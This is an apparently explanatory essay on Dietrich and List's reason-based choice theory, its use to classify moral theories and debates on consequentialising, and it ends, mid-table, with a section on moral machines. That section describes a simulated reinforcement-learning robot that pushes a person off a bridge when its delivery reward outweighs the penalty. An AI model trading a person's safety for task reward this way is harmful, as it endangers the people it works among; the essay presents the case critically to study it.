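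A mentalist can answer that the two utility functions differ only in scale, whereas the two reasons structures describe different states of mind. In one, size means nothing to Coco until there is chocolate, and in the other he sees the sizes all along. The question is more than a choice of notation because it should be possible to find evidence, perhaps by asking him afterwards which fruits were big. His answer wouldn't be decisive, since he could have noticed the sizes without caring about them.

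Dietrich and List make a similar point about Sen's polite guest. She may dislike breaking a norm, or she may want the other guests to think well of her. Both motives fit what she takes at the party, but they suggest different answers if someone asks her why. They could also lead to different choices elsewhere. If she only wants approval, she might take the largest slice when nobody is looking.

The mentalism behind reason-based choice does not require economists to explain choices through neuroscience. When a cat comes into the kitchen because it wants to eat and believes there is food there, you can predict that it would go to the living room if it smelled food there instead. Working this out from the cat's neurons would be hopeless in practice. Brain data may still help to decide between two psychological explanations.

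Some philosophers also defend behaviourism. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) finds it surprising that the theory has survived so much criticism, but observes that philosophers have recently produced new arguments for it. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) answers the objection that economists can't infer preferences from choices without appealing to mental states such as beliefs. Thoma argues that this objection establishes only a limited mentalism, on which economists must appeal to mental states to identify the options an agent is choosing between. Economists can accept this and still treat the preferences themselves as essentially behavioural.

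This position would let a behaviourist say that the polite guest sees the medium slice as "the largest on offer", without treating her preference as a further mental state. It is harder to apply to reasons structures, where most of the psychology is in how the agent perceives the options, so someone who accepts mental states in perception has already accepted much of what Dietrich and List want.

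Clarke challenges their functionalism in *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics*. He argues that functionalist hypotheses are hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs, unless functionalists place unwelcome restrictions on what counts as a cognitive variable. He also denies that there is a sharp line between mentalist and behavioural answers to the question of whether economists should study psychology. If he is right, calling a salient property a real mental state may add little to a description of how the agent would respond in various situations.

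A behaviourist can reject the cup-colour explanation because it makes the wrong prediction about coffee in a white cup, so this argument doesn't need to be settled for that example. The argument matters in Coco's case, because the two explanations of his choices make the same prediction every time.

### Three ways to predict a new choice

Unlike the classical theory, a reasons structure can predict choices between options that the classical ranking doesn't cover, because new options may have familiar properties. Dietrich and List define three predictors. Each takes a structure (M, ≥) that fits the observed choices and extends it to new contexts. All three keep the same ranking of bundles but differ in how closely a new context must resemble the observed ones.

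- The **cautious predictor** applies if the new context offers exactly the same full bundles of properties as some observed context.
- The **semi-courageous predictor** applies if the new context has the same context properties as some observed context, and the options as the agent perceives them match those in some observed context. These can be two different observed contexts.
- The **courageous predictor** is similar, but requires a match only in causally relevant context properties, meaning those that can affect what the agent cares about.

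A context property is causally relevant if two contexts differ in whether they have it, the agent cares about different things in them, and no other observed context lies between them in its context properties. The last condition is meant to avoid attributing the change to the wrong property. Suppose an observer sees Coco choose from baskets with neither chocolate nor music, with music alone, and with both. Music alone makes no difference, so only chocolate is causally relevant. If the observer never sees him choose with music alone, both properties count as causally relevant, because either could explain the change. The courageous predictor then makes no prediction about a basket with chocolate but no music.

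An example that adds "music playing" to the five properties in P shows how the predictors differ. An observer has watched Bonnie choose between one apple and one banana in every combination of sizes, always in a quiet room with no chocolate. She took the bigger fruit when the sizes differed and was happy with either when they were the same. The observer attributes to her a structure in which she cares only about size. The table shows what each predictor implies for four new baskets.

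| New basket | Cautious | Semi-courageous | Courageous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small mango and big pineapple, quiet room | pineapple | pineapple | pineapple |
| Two small apples and big banana, quiet room | no prediction | banana | banana |
| Two small apples and big banana, music playing | no prediction | no prediction | banana |
| Small apple, medium mango and big banana, quiet room | no prediction | no prediction | no prediction |

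Bonnie has never seen a mango or a pineapple. But the bundles on offer are {small} and {big}, as they were when she chose between a small apple and a big banana, so even the cautious predictor applies.

When there are two small apples, each has the bundle {small, polite}, which no fruit had in the observed baskets, so the cautious predictor can't be used. But the room is still quiet and there is no chocolate, so the context properties are the same as before and Bonnie should still care only about size. She sees the fruits as {small} and {big}, and the semi-courageous predictor predicts that she will take the banana.

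No observed context has the same context properties as the one with music, so the semi-courageous predictor doesn't apply either. The courageous predictor applies because Bonnie cared about the same properties in every observed context. No context property is causally relevant in her structure, so its prediction rests on the assumption that music won't change what she cares about.

Even the courageous predictor is fairly conservative. Bonnie's ranking implies that she will take the big banana from the last basket, but the predictor makes no prediction because the set of perceived options is new. She has chosen between every pair of sizes but never from all three at once. Dietrich and List mention that one could go further and make a prediction whenever the agent's ranking puts one of the perceived bundles at least as high as all the others.

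### When the predictions are accurate

The three predictors rely on increasingly strong assumptions. Dietrich and List prove that each is accurate, in every context it applies to, under the following conditions:

- The cautious predictor is accurate if some reasons structure explains all the agent's choices, observed and unobserved.
- The semi-courageous predictor is accurate if the particular structure that the observer has attributed to the agent can be extended to explain all her choices.
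- The courageous predictor is accurate if the attributed structure can be extended in this way without adding any causally relevant context properties.

An observer can meet the condition for cautious prediction without having found the right structure. If any structure explains the agent's choices, those choices satisfy Axiom 2, so she must choose the same bundles whenever the same bundles are on offer. Every structure that fits the observed choices therefore leads to the same cautious predictions. The observer may be wrong about whether the guest is Bonnie or Pauline and still correctly predict that she will take the pineapple.

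Bolder predictions depend on the structure the observer attributes to the agent. Suppose the guest is Pauline, but the observer takes her for Bonnie. The observed choices fit both women's structures, and parsimony favours Bonnie's because it has fewer salient properties. When the basket holds two small apples and a big banana, the semi-courageous predictor based on Bonnie's structure predicts that the guest will take the banana, but she takes an apple. The condition for accuracy fails because the attributed structure leaves out "polite". The observer can't add that property for the new basket alone, because the new basket has the same context properties as the observed ones.

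William shows how a courageous prediction can go wrong. If an observer has seen him choose only when there was no chocolate, he looks just like Pauline, and no context property seems causally relevant. For example, the observer may have seen him take a small apple from a basket with two small apples, a big banana and a small orange. The courageous prediction is that he will do the same if a small chocolate-covered pear replaces the orange. But with chocolate on offer, he forgets his manners and takes the banana.

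These conditions concern choices the observer hasn't yet seen, so the observed choices can't guarantee that they hold. Dietrich and List say that a large and representative sample of contexts makes them more plausible. Fitting choices from only a few similar baskets is weak evidence for a structure, because many other structures would fit them too. If none of the observed contexts included luxury goods, the observer can't tell from them whether luxury goods would change what the agent cares about.

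The theorem gives the conditions under which the predictions are accurate, but not how often real people meet them. Dietrich and List report no empirical test of the predictors. A useful test would fit reasons structures to people's choices in one set of contexts, record the predictions for another set in advance, and check how often each predictor is right. It would also compare the results with those of a model in which people always care about the same properties, to see whether letting their concerns vary improves the predictions.

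## Moral theories as accounts of what matters

In *What matters and how it matters*, Dietrich and List use their framework to represent moral theories. An observer has to infer which properties a guest choosing fruit cares about, but moral philosophers usually state what they think matters. A utilitarian, for example, thinks that only welfare matters and that more of it is better. The formalism hardly changes, but it no longer describes anyone's psychology. A property counts because it is morally relevant according to the theory, whether or not anyone cares about it, and the result is a set of permissible options instead of a predicted choice.

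### From what matters to what is permissible

A rightness function R gives a moral theory's verdicts. For each context K, R(K) is the set of available options that are morally permissible. Formally, R is a choice function, except that R(K) can be empty, in which case the agent faces a moral dilemma.

In the moral version, a reasons structure has these two parts:

- The normative relevance function, N, assigns to each context K the set N(K) of properties that matter morally in K.
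- The weighing relation, written ≥, determines which sets of properties outweigh which others.

N takes the place of the salience function M and meets the same condition. The morally relevant properties of option x in context K are

N(x, K) = P(x, K) ∩ N(K),

and the permissible options are

R(K) = {x ∈ K : N(x, K) ≥ N(y, K) for all y ∈ K}.

An option is therefore permissible if its relevant properties outweigh, or tie with, those of every available option.

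A list of verdicts would show that a certain lie was wrong, and a ranking of acts would add that telling the truth was better, but neither would show why. A reasons structure also identifies what made telling the truth better, such as the fact that it deceived nobody.

### Three theories and two distributions

Suppose three people are each entitled to a welfare level of 5, and a social planner can give them either (9, 4, 4) or (5, 5, 4). Three of Dietrich and List's example theories rank the two options in three different ways.

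- **Utilitarianism** requires the distribution with the highest total welfare. The relevant properties have the form "the total welfare is w", and a higher total outweighs a lower one.
- **Entitlement satisfaction** requires the distribution that gives the most people at least what they are entitled to. The relevant properties have the form "person i gets what she is entitled to", and a larger set of them outweighs a smaller one.
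- **Satisficing utilitarianism** permits any distribution with a total at least 0.8 times as great as every alternative's. The only relevant property is being good enough in this sense, and having it outweighs lacking it.

| Theory | (9, 4, 4) | (5, 5, 4) | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | total of 17 | total of 14 | (9, 4, 4) |
| Entitlement satisfaction | 1 person gets her due | 2 people get their due | (5, 5, 4) |
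| Satisficing utilitarianism | good enough | good enough | both |

The second distribution is good enough because 0.8 × 17 is 13.6, which is less than 14.

Now suppose the first person has worked harder than the others, so the entitlements are (9, 4, 4) instead of (5, 5, 5). The first distribution gives all three people their due and the second gives only two people theirs, so the entitlement theory now requires the first. The other two theories' verdicts do not change.

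Satisficing utilitarianism is sensitive to a different feature of the context, the available alternatives. Suppose three options have total welfare of 100, 85 and 70.

| Available totals | Lowest permissible total | Permissible |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 85, 70 | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 100 and 85 |
| 85, 70 | 0.8 × 85 = 68 | 85 and 70 |

Removing the best option makes the worst one permissible, although the worst one has not changed. A utilitarian would never permit an option worth 70 while one worth 85 was available.

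### Six ways in which moral theories differ

Dietrich and List define six familiar distinctions between moral theories in terms of N and the weighing relation.

A theory is consequentialist if only option properties ever matter, and non-consequentialist otherwise. Utilitarianism is consequentialist because a distribution has the same total welfare in every context. Entitlement satisfaction is non-consequentialist because the number of people who get their due from a distribution can change with the context, as when (9, 4, 4) gave one person her due under the first set of entitlements and three people theirs under the second.

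This definition gives sensible results only if the description of an option includes all its consequences. If a modeller described the planner's options only as "tax A" and "tax B", and treated each tax's effects as part of the context, total welfare would become a relational property, and even utilitarianism would count as non-consequentialist.

A theory is universalist if the same properties matter in every context and relativist if different properties matter in different contexts. All three example theories are universalist. Under the entitlement theory, the number of people who get their due always matters, even though what they are due can change. A theory on which welfare matters in hospitals and entitlements matter in law courts would be relativist. Dietrich and List suggest that communitarians sometimes hold views like this because they think social conventions determine what matters.

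A theory could also vary the weights it gives to the same properties. Suppose parents should promote the welfare of all children but give double weight to their own. Alf is Alfie's father and Bert is Bertie's. One option gives Alfie 5 units of welfare and Bertie 2, and the other gives Alfie 3 and Bertie 5. The options score 12 and 11 for Alf, who must choose the first, but 9 and 13 for Bert, who must choose the second.

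Suppose a parent's choice affects two children, and the parent should count their own child's welfare double. We could describe this with a weighing relation that changes with the parent, or with a single weighing relation whose relevant properties are the welfare of the agent's own child and the welfare of the other child. Both give the same verdicts. Dietrich and List prove that a fixed weighing relation can replace a changing one in any theory where the context properties that alter the weighing are never themselves morally relevant.

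**Agent-neutral or agent-relative.** A theory is agent-neutral if it makes no difference who the agent is. Ethical egoism is agent-relative because it requires each person to maximise her own welfare. If the three people in the planner's example could choose for themselves, egoism would require the first to choose (9, 4, 4) and the second to choose (5, 5, 4), and would allow the third to choose either.

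We can represent egoism in two ways. One is to let N vary with the agent, so that only the first person's welfare matters when she is the agent and only the second person's when he is. Egoism is then consequentialist but relativist. The other is to say that the same thing always matters, the agent's own welfare. Egoism is then universalist but non-consequentialist, because whether a distribution has the property "the agent's welfare is 9" depends on who the agent is.

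An example from Bernard Williams fits the second pattern. An army captain is about to kill ten innocent people, but offers to spare nine of them if a passer-by, Jim, kills the other one. If only the number of deaths matters, Jim must accept. Suppose instead that the property "the agent kills someone" also matters, and that any option without it outweighs any option with it. Jim must then decline, and the captain will kill all ten. Morally, the captain may not choose those same ten deaths, because he would be the agent who kills.

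A theory is **monistic** if each option has exactly one relevant property in each context, and **pluralistic** if some option has more than one. Utilitarianism is monistic, but adding a rule against violating rights would make it pluralistic. The entitlement theory is also pluralistic, because (5, 5, 4) has one relevant property for each of the two people who get their due. This distinction depends on how we count properties. If the relevant property were "exactly two people get their due", the entitlement theory would be monistic.

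**Atomistic or holistic.** A theory is atomistic if its weighing relation is separable, and holistic if it isn't. The entitlement theory is atomistic because each person who gets her due counts for the same amount, whoever else gets theirs. Dancy's view of reasons is holistic. He thinks the fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason against it, but can be a reason for it when the act is a protest against a law that interferes in private life. In symbols,

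∅ > {illegal}, but {illegal, protest} > {protest}.

Adding "protest" to both sides has reversed the comparison, which separability rules out.

**Teleological or non-teleological.** A theory is teleological if its weighing relation is transitive and ranks every set of properties at least as high as itself. We can then read the relation as "at least as good as". Dietrich and List treat this as a question of how properties matter, and they separate it from whether a theory is consequentialist, which depends on what properties matter. Many philosophers treat being teleological as part of being consequentialist.

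An example inspired by the philosopher Larry Temkin shows why this is useful. An agent can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. Suppose these options produce total welfare of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000, respectively. Many people would prevent the considerable impairments rather than cure the terminal illness, and prevent the slight impairments rather than the considerable ones, because each choice produces more welfare. But they would cure the terminal illness rather than prevent the slight impairments, because it seems disrespectful to let someone die to spare others a trivial harm.

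Temkin takes cases like this as evidence that "better than" is not transitive. Dietrich and List instead add a relational property, "disrespectful". Saving people from the slight impairment has this property only when curing the terminal illness is also possible. Any option without the property outweighs any option with it, and if two options are alike in this respect, the one with more welfare outweighs the one with less. This weighing relation is transitive and gives all three verdicts, so the theory is teleological but not consequentialist.

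The verdicts on pairs don't settle which account is right, but a choice among all three options could. If disrespect matters, the agent must save the 10,000, since that option has more welfare than the other one that isn't disrespectful. If the weighing relation instead goes in a circle, every option loses to another and none is permissible. Dietrich and List also consider a rule that permits whichever options outweigh or tie with the most others. Under that rule, all three options in the circle would be permissible.

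### Dilemmas and heroic acts

Some philosophers think that an agent can face a choice in which every option is wrong. Suppose an agent has only two options, one that violates one right and another that violates two. On the view that Robert Nozick called "utilitarianism of rights", the agent should minimise violations, so the first option is permissible. On a stricter view, violating a right is always wrong, so both options are wrong.

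To represent the stricter view, Dietrich and List use a weighing relation in which only the empty set, which stands for no violations, outweighs anything. A set containing a violation doesn't even tie with itself. If every set tied with itself, an option would always be permissible when it was the only one available, even if it were murder.

Dilemmas can also arise because options are too different to compare. The standard rule then permits neither option, whereas the more permissive rule, which selects every option that nothing strictly outweighs, permits both. For Dietrich and List, moral theories can differ in which of these rules they hold. A philosopher who thinks that incomparable options are both acceptable needs the more permissive rule, because the standard rule permits both only if they are ranked as equally good.

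In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) argues that consequentialists must accept the permissive rule. Suppose I promised to show you one of the most impressive sights in Britain and took you to Salisbury Cathedral. You then learn that the cathedral and Stonehenge are incomparable, so the cathedral is not at least as impressive as Stonehenge, but that no sight in Britain is more impressive than the cathedral. Brown thinks you would have no grounds for complaint, since a sight that nothing surpasses is one of the most impressive. Likewise, an option that nothing surpasses is one of the best, and a consequentialist can't call one of the best options wrong. A finite set of options with a transitive ranking always contains at least one such option, so on this view a consequentialist can't accept dilemmas of either kind.

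Supererogatory acts, at the other extreme, go beyond what duty requires. A rightness function can't identify them, because it only separates permissible options from impermissible ones. In a footnote, Dietrich and List suggest adding a second function, H, which selects the options that a saint or hero would choose from the permissible ones. An option is supererogatory if it is in H(K) and some other permissible option isn't.

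For example, suppose that under satisficing utilitarianism a hero always chooses the highest total. When the totals are 100, 85 and 70, 100 and 85 are permissible, but only 100 is supererogatory. When 100 is unavailable, 85 and 70 are permissible and 85 becomes supererogatory. However, Dietrich and List don't derive H from a reasons structure, so their framework doesn't yet explain what makes an act heroic.

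### Can every moral theory become consequentialist?

A standard objection to utilitarianism is that it would permit killing an innocent person whenever doing so produced slightly more happiness. A consequentialist can reply that the killing itself is a bad consequence. In 1993 Dreier called this kind of move "consequentialising". It takes whatever features of an act are relevant in a non-consequentialist theory and treats them as features of the act's outcome.

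Counting wrongful acts as bad outcomes is not always enough. Suppose Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Most people think he should keep his promise, but two broken promises are surely worse than one. *Consequentializing*, Douglas Portmore's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the usual solution, which is to let the ranking of outcomes depend on who is ranking them. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should prefer the outcome in which he keeps his and the other two break theirs, although a bystander has no good reason to.

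People consequentialise for different reasons. Portmore does it because he finds consequentialism attractive but wants to avoid utilitarianism's unwelcome verdicts. In his version, what an agent may do depends on which outcomes she has reason to prefer. The philosopher Seth Lazar wants to apply decision theory to a non-consequentialist theory when the agent has incomplete information. Dreier wants to show that the distinction between consequentialism and its rivals is unimportant.

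A simple recipe seems to work for any theory. Within each choice, rank the outcomes of permissible acts above the outcomes of impermissible ones. But these separate rankings may not fit together into a single ranking. Brown worked out when they do. He defines consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of outcomes for everyone to maximise, and proves that a theory's verdicts fit this definition if and only if they meet three conditions:

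- **Agent neutrality:** Agents who face the same possible outcomes have the same permissible options.
- **No moral dilemmas:** Every choice includes at least one permissible option.
- **Dominance:** If x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is never right in any choice that includes x.

Satisficing utilitarianism violates the dominance condition. If three options have total utilities of 100, 85 and 70, the option with 85 is right and the one with 70 is wrong. If the option with 100 is removed, the one with 70 becomes right, even though the one with 85 is still available. An absolute ban on violating rights fails the second condition if an agent can't avoid violating at least one right. In Jim's case, the rule against killing fails the first condition, because Jim may choose the outcome in which the captain kills ten people, but the captain may not choose it.

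Brown considers whether rankings that depend on the agent could avoid the first problem. Such a ranking would compare outcomes from particular people's points of view. But it would also have to compare an outcome from your point of view with one from mine, and these comparisons never affect what either of us should do. Many different rankings would therefore fit the same verdicts about what people should do, so there would be no single good for everyone to maximise. This argument assumes that everyone must maximise the same good. Portmore could reply that he only needs one ranking for each agent, and the verdicts do determine how each agent should rank her own options.

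*Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* challenges Brown more directly. It proposes a theory that assesses outcomes in first-personal terms and argues that rules like the one in Jim's case are compatible with agent-neutral consequentialism.

Even with the agent fixed, some attempts to consequentialise ordinary morality fail Brown's dominance condition. Most people think you may give your last aspirin to a stranger with a mild headache even if your own headache is worse. Ted Sider's self/other utilitarianism permits this by using two rankings, one for overall welfare and one for the welfare of everyone except the agent. An act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher on both. Suppose the aspirin would be worth 10 to you and 2 to the stranger, and you could instead give the stranger a better pill worth 3.

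| Act | Overall welfare | Welfare of others |
|---|---|---|
| Take the aspirin | 10 | 0 |
| Give the aspirin | 2 | 2 |
| Give the better pill | 3 | 3 |

Without the better pill, you may take the aspirin or give it away. Once you have the better pill, giving the aspirin instead is wrong, because the better pill ranks higher on both rankings. But you may still take the aspirin yourself, and the dominance condition forbids this pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this theory consequentialist and Brown's definition excludes it, so part of the dispute about what can be consequentialised is about what "consequentialist" means.

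Dietrich and List also think consequentialising has limits, but they draw them differently because their definition allows only option properties to matter. They point out that Dreier and Portmore also count properties that depend on the agent, which would make the rule against killing in Jim's case consequentialist. But the norm against taking the largest slice of cake would still be non-consequentialist, because it depends on the available slices, not on the agent. If consequentialists allowed properties of that kind too, almost any theory would count as consequentialist. Consequentialists could also build the context into the options, but this is the same trivial move that lets a preference relation fit any choices.

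Others doubt that consequentialising is worthwhile even where it works. Benjamin Sachs calls it a double-edged sword. If the consequentialist can find a ranking of outcomes that fits ordinary moral verdicts, a non-consequentialist can adopt the same ranking and agree that we may always bring about the outcome we have most reason to prefer. Her theory then shares what was supposed to be consequentialism's special attraction. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that consequentialists also claim that acts are right *because* of those preferences, but it acknowledges that Paul Hurley denies that this claim is compelling.

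Muñoz (2020) argues in *The Rejection of Consequentializing* that consequentialism is compelling because of an outcome-based view of action, on which there is no real difference between killing and letting die. A consequentialist who says that killing is worse than letting die has given up the view that made her theory attractive.

### Same verdicts, different reasons

Brown imagines an objection to the whole procedure. Building a consequentialist theory with the same verdicts as Kant's doesn't show that Kant was a consequentialist, just as building a blue replica of your red house next door doesn't make your house blue. Brown sets this problem aside by treating "the good" as just a name for whatever we ought to maximise, but the objection is serious for anyone who wants a moral theory to explain its verdicts.

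Satisficing utilitarianism shows how two explanations can give the same verdicts. Dietrich and List represent it with a relational property, being good enough compared with the alternatives. But total welfare gives the same verdicts with this weighing relation, as long as all the totals are positive:

{total w} ≥ {total w′} if and only if w ≥ 0.8w′.

1. 85 ties with 100, because each is at least 0.8 times the other.
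2. 70 ties with 85 for the same reason.
3. 100 strictly outweighs 70, because 70 is less than 80.

A total of 100 rules out 70 when all three totals are available, but nothing rules out 70 when 100 is missing. These are the same verdicts as before, but this weighing relation isn't transitive, because 70 ties with 85 and 85 ties with 100, yet 70 loses to 100.

Dietrich and List claim that only a reasons structure with context-related properties could represent satisficing utilitarianism. This is true only if the weighing relation must be transitive, which they don't require. An abstract example in their appendix has the same form. Of its three options, x, y and z, y is wrong whenever x is available, and everything else is permissible. They show that option properties can explain these verdicts, but only with an intransitive weighing relation. If x, y and z have totals of 100, 70 and 85, the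 verdicts are exactly those of satisficing utilitarianism.

Satisficing utilitarianism is therefore teleological but not consequentialist if we explain it with the relational property, and consequentialist but not teleological if we explain it with total welfare and the intransitive relation. The two explanations also differ about the options with totals of 100 and 85. On the first, both options are good enough and nothing else about them matters. On the second, their difference in total welfare matters, but it is too small for either option to outweigh the other.

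Dietrich and List call the general phenomenon "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content". A theory's deontic content is its verdicts about what is permissible. They ask which of their six distinctions these verdicts can settle. The table gives their answers for verdicts that have at least one reason-based explanation.

| Kind of theory | What it requires | Can it always give the same verdicts? |
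|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | only option properties matter | no |
| Universalist | the same properties matter in every context | yes |
| Agent-neutral, first sense | the same properties matter for every agent | yes |
| Agent-neutral, second sense | no relevant property depends on the agent | no |
| Monistic | each option has one relevant property | only with artificial properties |
| Atomistic | the weighing relation is separable | only with artificial properties |
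| Teleological | the relation is transitive and ranks every set at least as high as itself | no |

The method that gave Coco fixed concerns also answers the question about universalism. It means a relativist can never prove from verdicts alone that different things matter in different contexts. But a universalist who wants to match the relativist's verdicts may have to let context properties matter, and so give up consequentialism. The answer for teleology matters less than it seems to, because Dietrich and List aren't sure that many plausible moral theories need an intransitive weighing relation.

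Dreier thinks such differences matter little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that every plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts in every possible world. The two would then be different notations for one theory, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature, and the distinction between consequentialism and non-consequentialism would be empty.

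Dietrich and List compare this with instrumentalism in the philosophy of science, the view that a theory only needs to fit the observations. They say that anyone who thinks normative reasons are important should reject it. They quote Portmore, who holds that moral theories are "in the business of specifying what makes acts right", so two theories can imply the same verdict on every act and still be different.

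This reply seems right, because the temperature comparison leaves out the explanations. Someone might believe that we should maximise pleasure because God wills it. A secular utilitarian would agree with her about whether each act is right but deny that God's will helps explain why. They can't both be correct about why the acts are right, whereas the two temperature readings don't conflict. Dreier would have to say that the disagreement about God's will is not a *moral* disagreement, which is hard to accept if morality includes the reasons for acting.

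Parfit hoped to show that the best versions of consequentialism, Kantianism and contractualism agree. Baumann argues that agreement about which acts are wrong wouldn't settle why they are wrong, so Parfit would be left with theories that give the same verdicts but incompatible explanations. Baumann's later book, *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories*, applies the same idea to consequentialising. Its chapter *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics* notes that the recipe for consequentialising resembles an "algorithmic" strategy in the philosophy of science and shares some of its shortcomings. If a mechanical procedure can produce a rival to any theory, the rival's existence may be little reason to take it seriously.

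In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz objects that nothing explains what makes a property count. The objection applies to moral theories too, but it is less serious for a theory like utilitarianism, whose supporters say what matters, than for a collection of someone's moral verdicts.

### When the outcome is uncertain

An agent often has to choose without knowing what will happen. In their paper on moral theories, Dietrich and List include this uncertainty by treating gambles as options. A gamble's expected welfare and the lowest welfare it could produce are then both option properties.

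An agent may also have to choose without probabilities. Suppose a town can build a flood barrier at a cost of 100. Without the barrier, a flood would cost 1,000.

| Choice | Payoff without a flood | Payoff with a flood | Greatest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| No barrier | 0 | −1,000 | 900 |

The maximax rule requires the choice with the best possible payoff, so the town must not build. The rule of minimising regret compares each payoff with the best the town could have had in the same weather, and requires the town to build. Of these two rules, only maximax is consequentialist, because a choice's regret depends on the alternatives and its best possible payoff doesn't. If the town maximised its expected payoff instead, it would build whenever the chance of a flood was above 10%.

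Uncertainty gives another reason to care about a theory's explanation. Suppose a satisficing utilitarian can choose a certain total of 85, or a gamble with a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of 60. If being good enough is what matters, she might choose the option most likely to be good enough. The certain 85 is always good enough, since it is at least 0.8 times either outcome of the gamble. The gamble is good enough only 60% of the time, because 60 is less than 0.8 times 85, which is 68. So she must choose the certain 85. If total welfare is what matters, she might compare expected totals instead. The gamble has an expected total of 84, which is more than 0.8 times 85, so both options are permissible.

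Dreier could correctly reply that these are now different theories, because they give different verdicts about gambles. But someone who knew only the original verdicts would have had no way to choose between the extensions. The reasons behind the verdicts suggest a choice but don't require it.

Schwarz's distinction between two kinds of reasons also applies to moral theories. A patient's health matters morally, while her allergy to penicillin is only a fact about what would harm her. Much everyday moral argument is about such facts, and people can disagree about them while agreeing completely on N and the weighing relation.

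## Artificial agents built to act on reasons

A reasons structure sets out a moral theory precisely enough that a machine could, in principle, apply it. List presented this idea at a May 2016 seminar on engineering moral agents, as Fisher, List and colleagues report in *Engineering Moral Machines*. A designer would supply the relevant properties and the weighing relation, and the machine would work out which options are permissible. The agents below that act on explicit reasons use John Horty's theory instead, in which facts support conclusions through rules that stronger reasons can defeat.

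### Reasons or a reward

Designers often train autonomous agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing the actions with the highest expected total reward. The obvious way to make such an agent behave morally is to add rewards for good behaviour and penalties for bad.

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a small simulated world in which a robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless someone pulls them out. If the robot moves onto a part of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person in.

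Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering on time and 4 for delivering late, and loses 5 for pushing someone off the bridge. Pushing the person and arriving on time is worth 5 points, so the robot pushes. If the designer raises the penalty to 7, pushing is worth 3 points and the robot waits. But it will push again when it carries a package worth 20 points if delivered on time, because pushing is then worth 13 points and waiting is still worth 4. An agent that treats the person's presence as a decisive reason to wait never makes this comparison.

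Baum and colleagues object that the reward method assumes the moral quality of actions can be measured in numbers. The designer also has to decide how moral rewards trade off against ordinary ones. And if someone asks why the robot waited, the only answer under this method is that waiting had the highest expected reward.

A defender of rewards could set the penalty for a push at 1,000, so that it outweighs the reward for delivering any package. But then a 1% chance that someone will step in front of the robot carries an expected penalty of 10 points, more than the 6 it gains by being on time, so it may hardly ever cross. Explicit rules have the opposite weakness, because a rule about people on the bridge applies only when someone is there, not when someone is merely likely to be. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) includes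 the neglect of consequences and their probabilities among the problems with the reason-based approach.

Adding everything up can give the wrong verdict even when the numbers are accurate. Fisher and colleagues quote an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving extremely painful shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If each viewer's annoyance counts for 1 and Jones's pain for 1,000,000, a machine that maximises the total will leave him there once more than a million people are watching. A designer using a reasons structure could leave the viewers' annoyance out of the relevant properties, or include it if they think the number of viewers matters.

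Fisher and colleagues compare two broad ways of building moral machines: imposing explicit constraints and training on examples. Explicit constraints allow formal verification, a mathematical proof that the machine's reasoning works as intended. But moral rules are often vague and conflicting, and nobody has a complete formalisation of common-sense morality. Training requires no such formalisation, only a large set of cases labelled with the right verdicts. People disagree about those verdicts, though, and a machine trained this way may be unable to explain why its actions are moral.

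The seminar's participants also asked whether a machine needs to know why an act is right, or only which acts are right. Knowing which acts are right is enough if the machine meets only situations that its designers foresaw, but in new situations the reason matters. A robot that waits because a person might fall can safely pass someone on a bridge with high railings, but one that has only learned to stop for people on bridges will keep waiting.

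### Facts, default rules and priorities

Baum and colleagues take their theory of reasons from Horty's 2012 book *Reasons as Defaults*. A default theory has three parts:

- W is a set of facts.
- D is a set of default rules. A default rule X → Y means that X supports Y unless a stronger reason defeats it.
- < is an order of priority among the rules, which may leave some of them unranked.

A scenario is any set of rules from D that the agent might act on. To test a scenario, we combine the facts with the conclusions of the rules in the scenario, and then ask three questions about every rule in D:

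1. Does the rule's premise follow? If so, the rule is triggered.
2. Does the opposite of the rule's conclusion follow? If so, the rule is conflicted.
3. Is there a triggered rule with higher priority whose conclusion, together with the facts, excludes this rule's conclusion? If so, the rule is defeated.

A rule is binding if it is triggered but neither conflicted nor defeated. A scenario is proper if the rules in it are exactly the binding ones. Proper scenarios are the ones an ideal reasoner could settle on.

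In the hardest state of the bridge world, one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge, between the robot and the drowning person. Baum and colleagues use two rules:

- Waiting rule: someone is on the bridge → wait.
- Rescue rule: someone is drowning → rescue them.

Someone is on the bridge, someone is drowning, and the robot can't both wait and rescue. Both rules are triggered in every scenario we test, and the rescue rule has priority.

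| Scenario | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | none | waiting | rescue | no |
| Waiting rule | rescue | waiting | none | no |
| Rescue rule | waiting | waiting | rescue | **yes** |
| Both rules | both | waiting | none | no |

The robot must therefore go to the rescue, even though it will push someone off the bridge on the way. Baum and colleagues want the robot to make a choice that good reasons can justify, but they don't claim to have found the right answer to the dilemma.

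If neither rule had priority, there would be two proper scenarios, one with only the waiting rule and one with only the rescue rule. We could then say that the robot has two obligations and can't meet both. Baum and colleagues prefer to say that it has one obligation, to either wait or rescue. Their robot picks one of the proper scenarios at random.

### The same dilemma as a reasons structure

Dietrich and List's format can represent the bridge world with two relational properties, "pushes someone in" and "leaves someone to drown". Both matter in every state. The weighing relation is

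∅ > {pushes} > {leaves} > {pushes, leaves},

where each set also ties with itself. The table shows the relevant properties of each option.

| State | Deliver at once | Wait | Rescue | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
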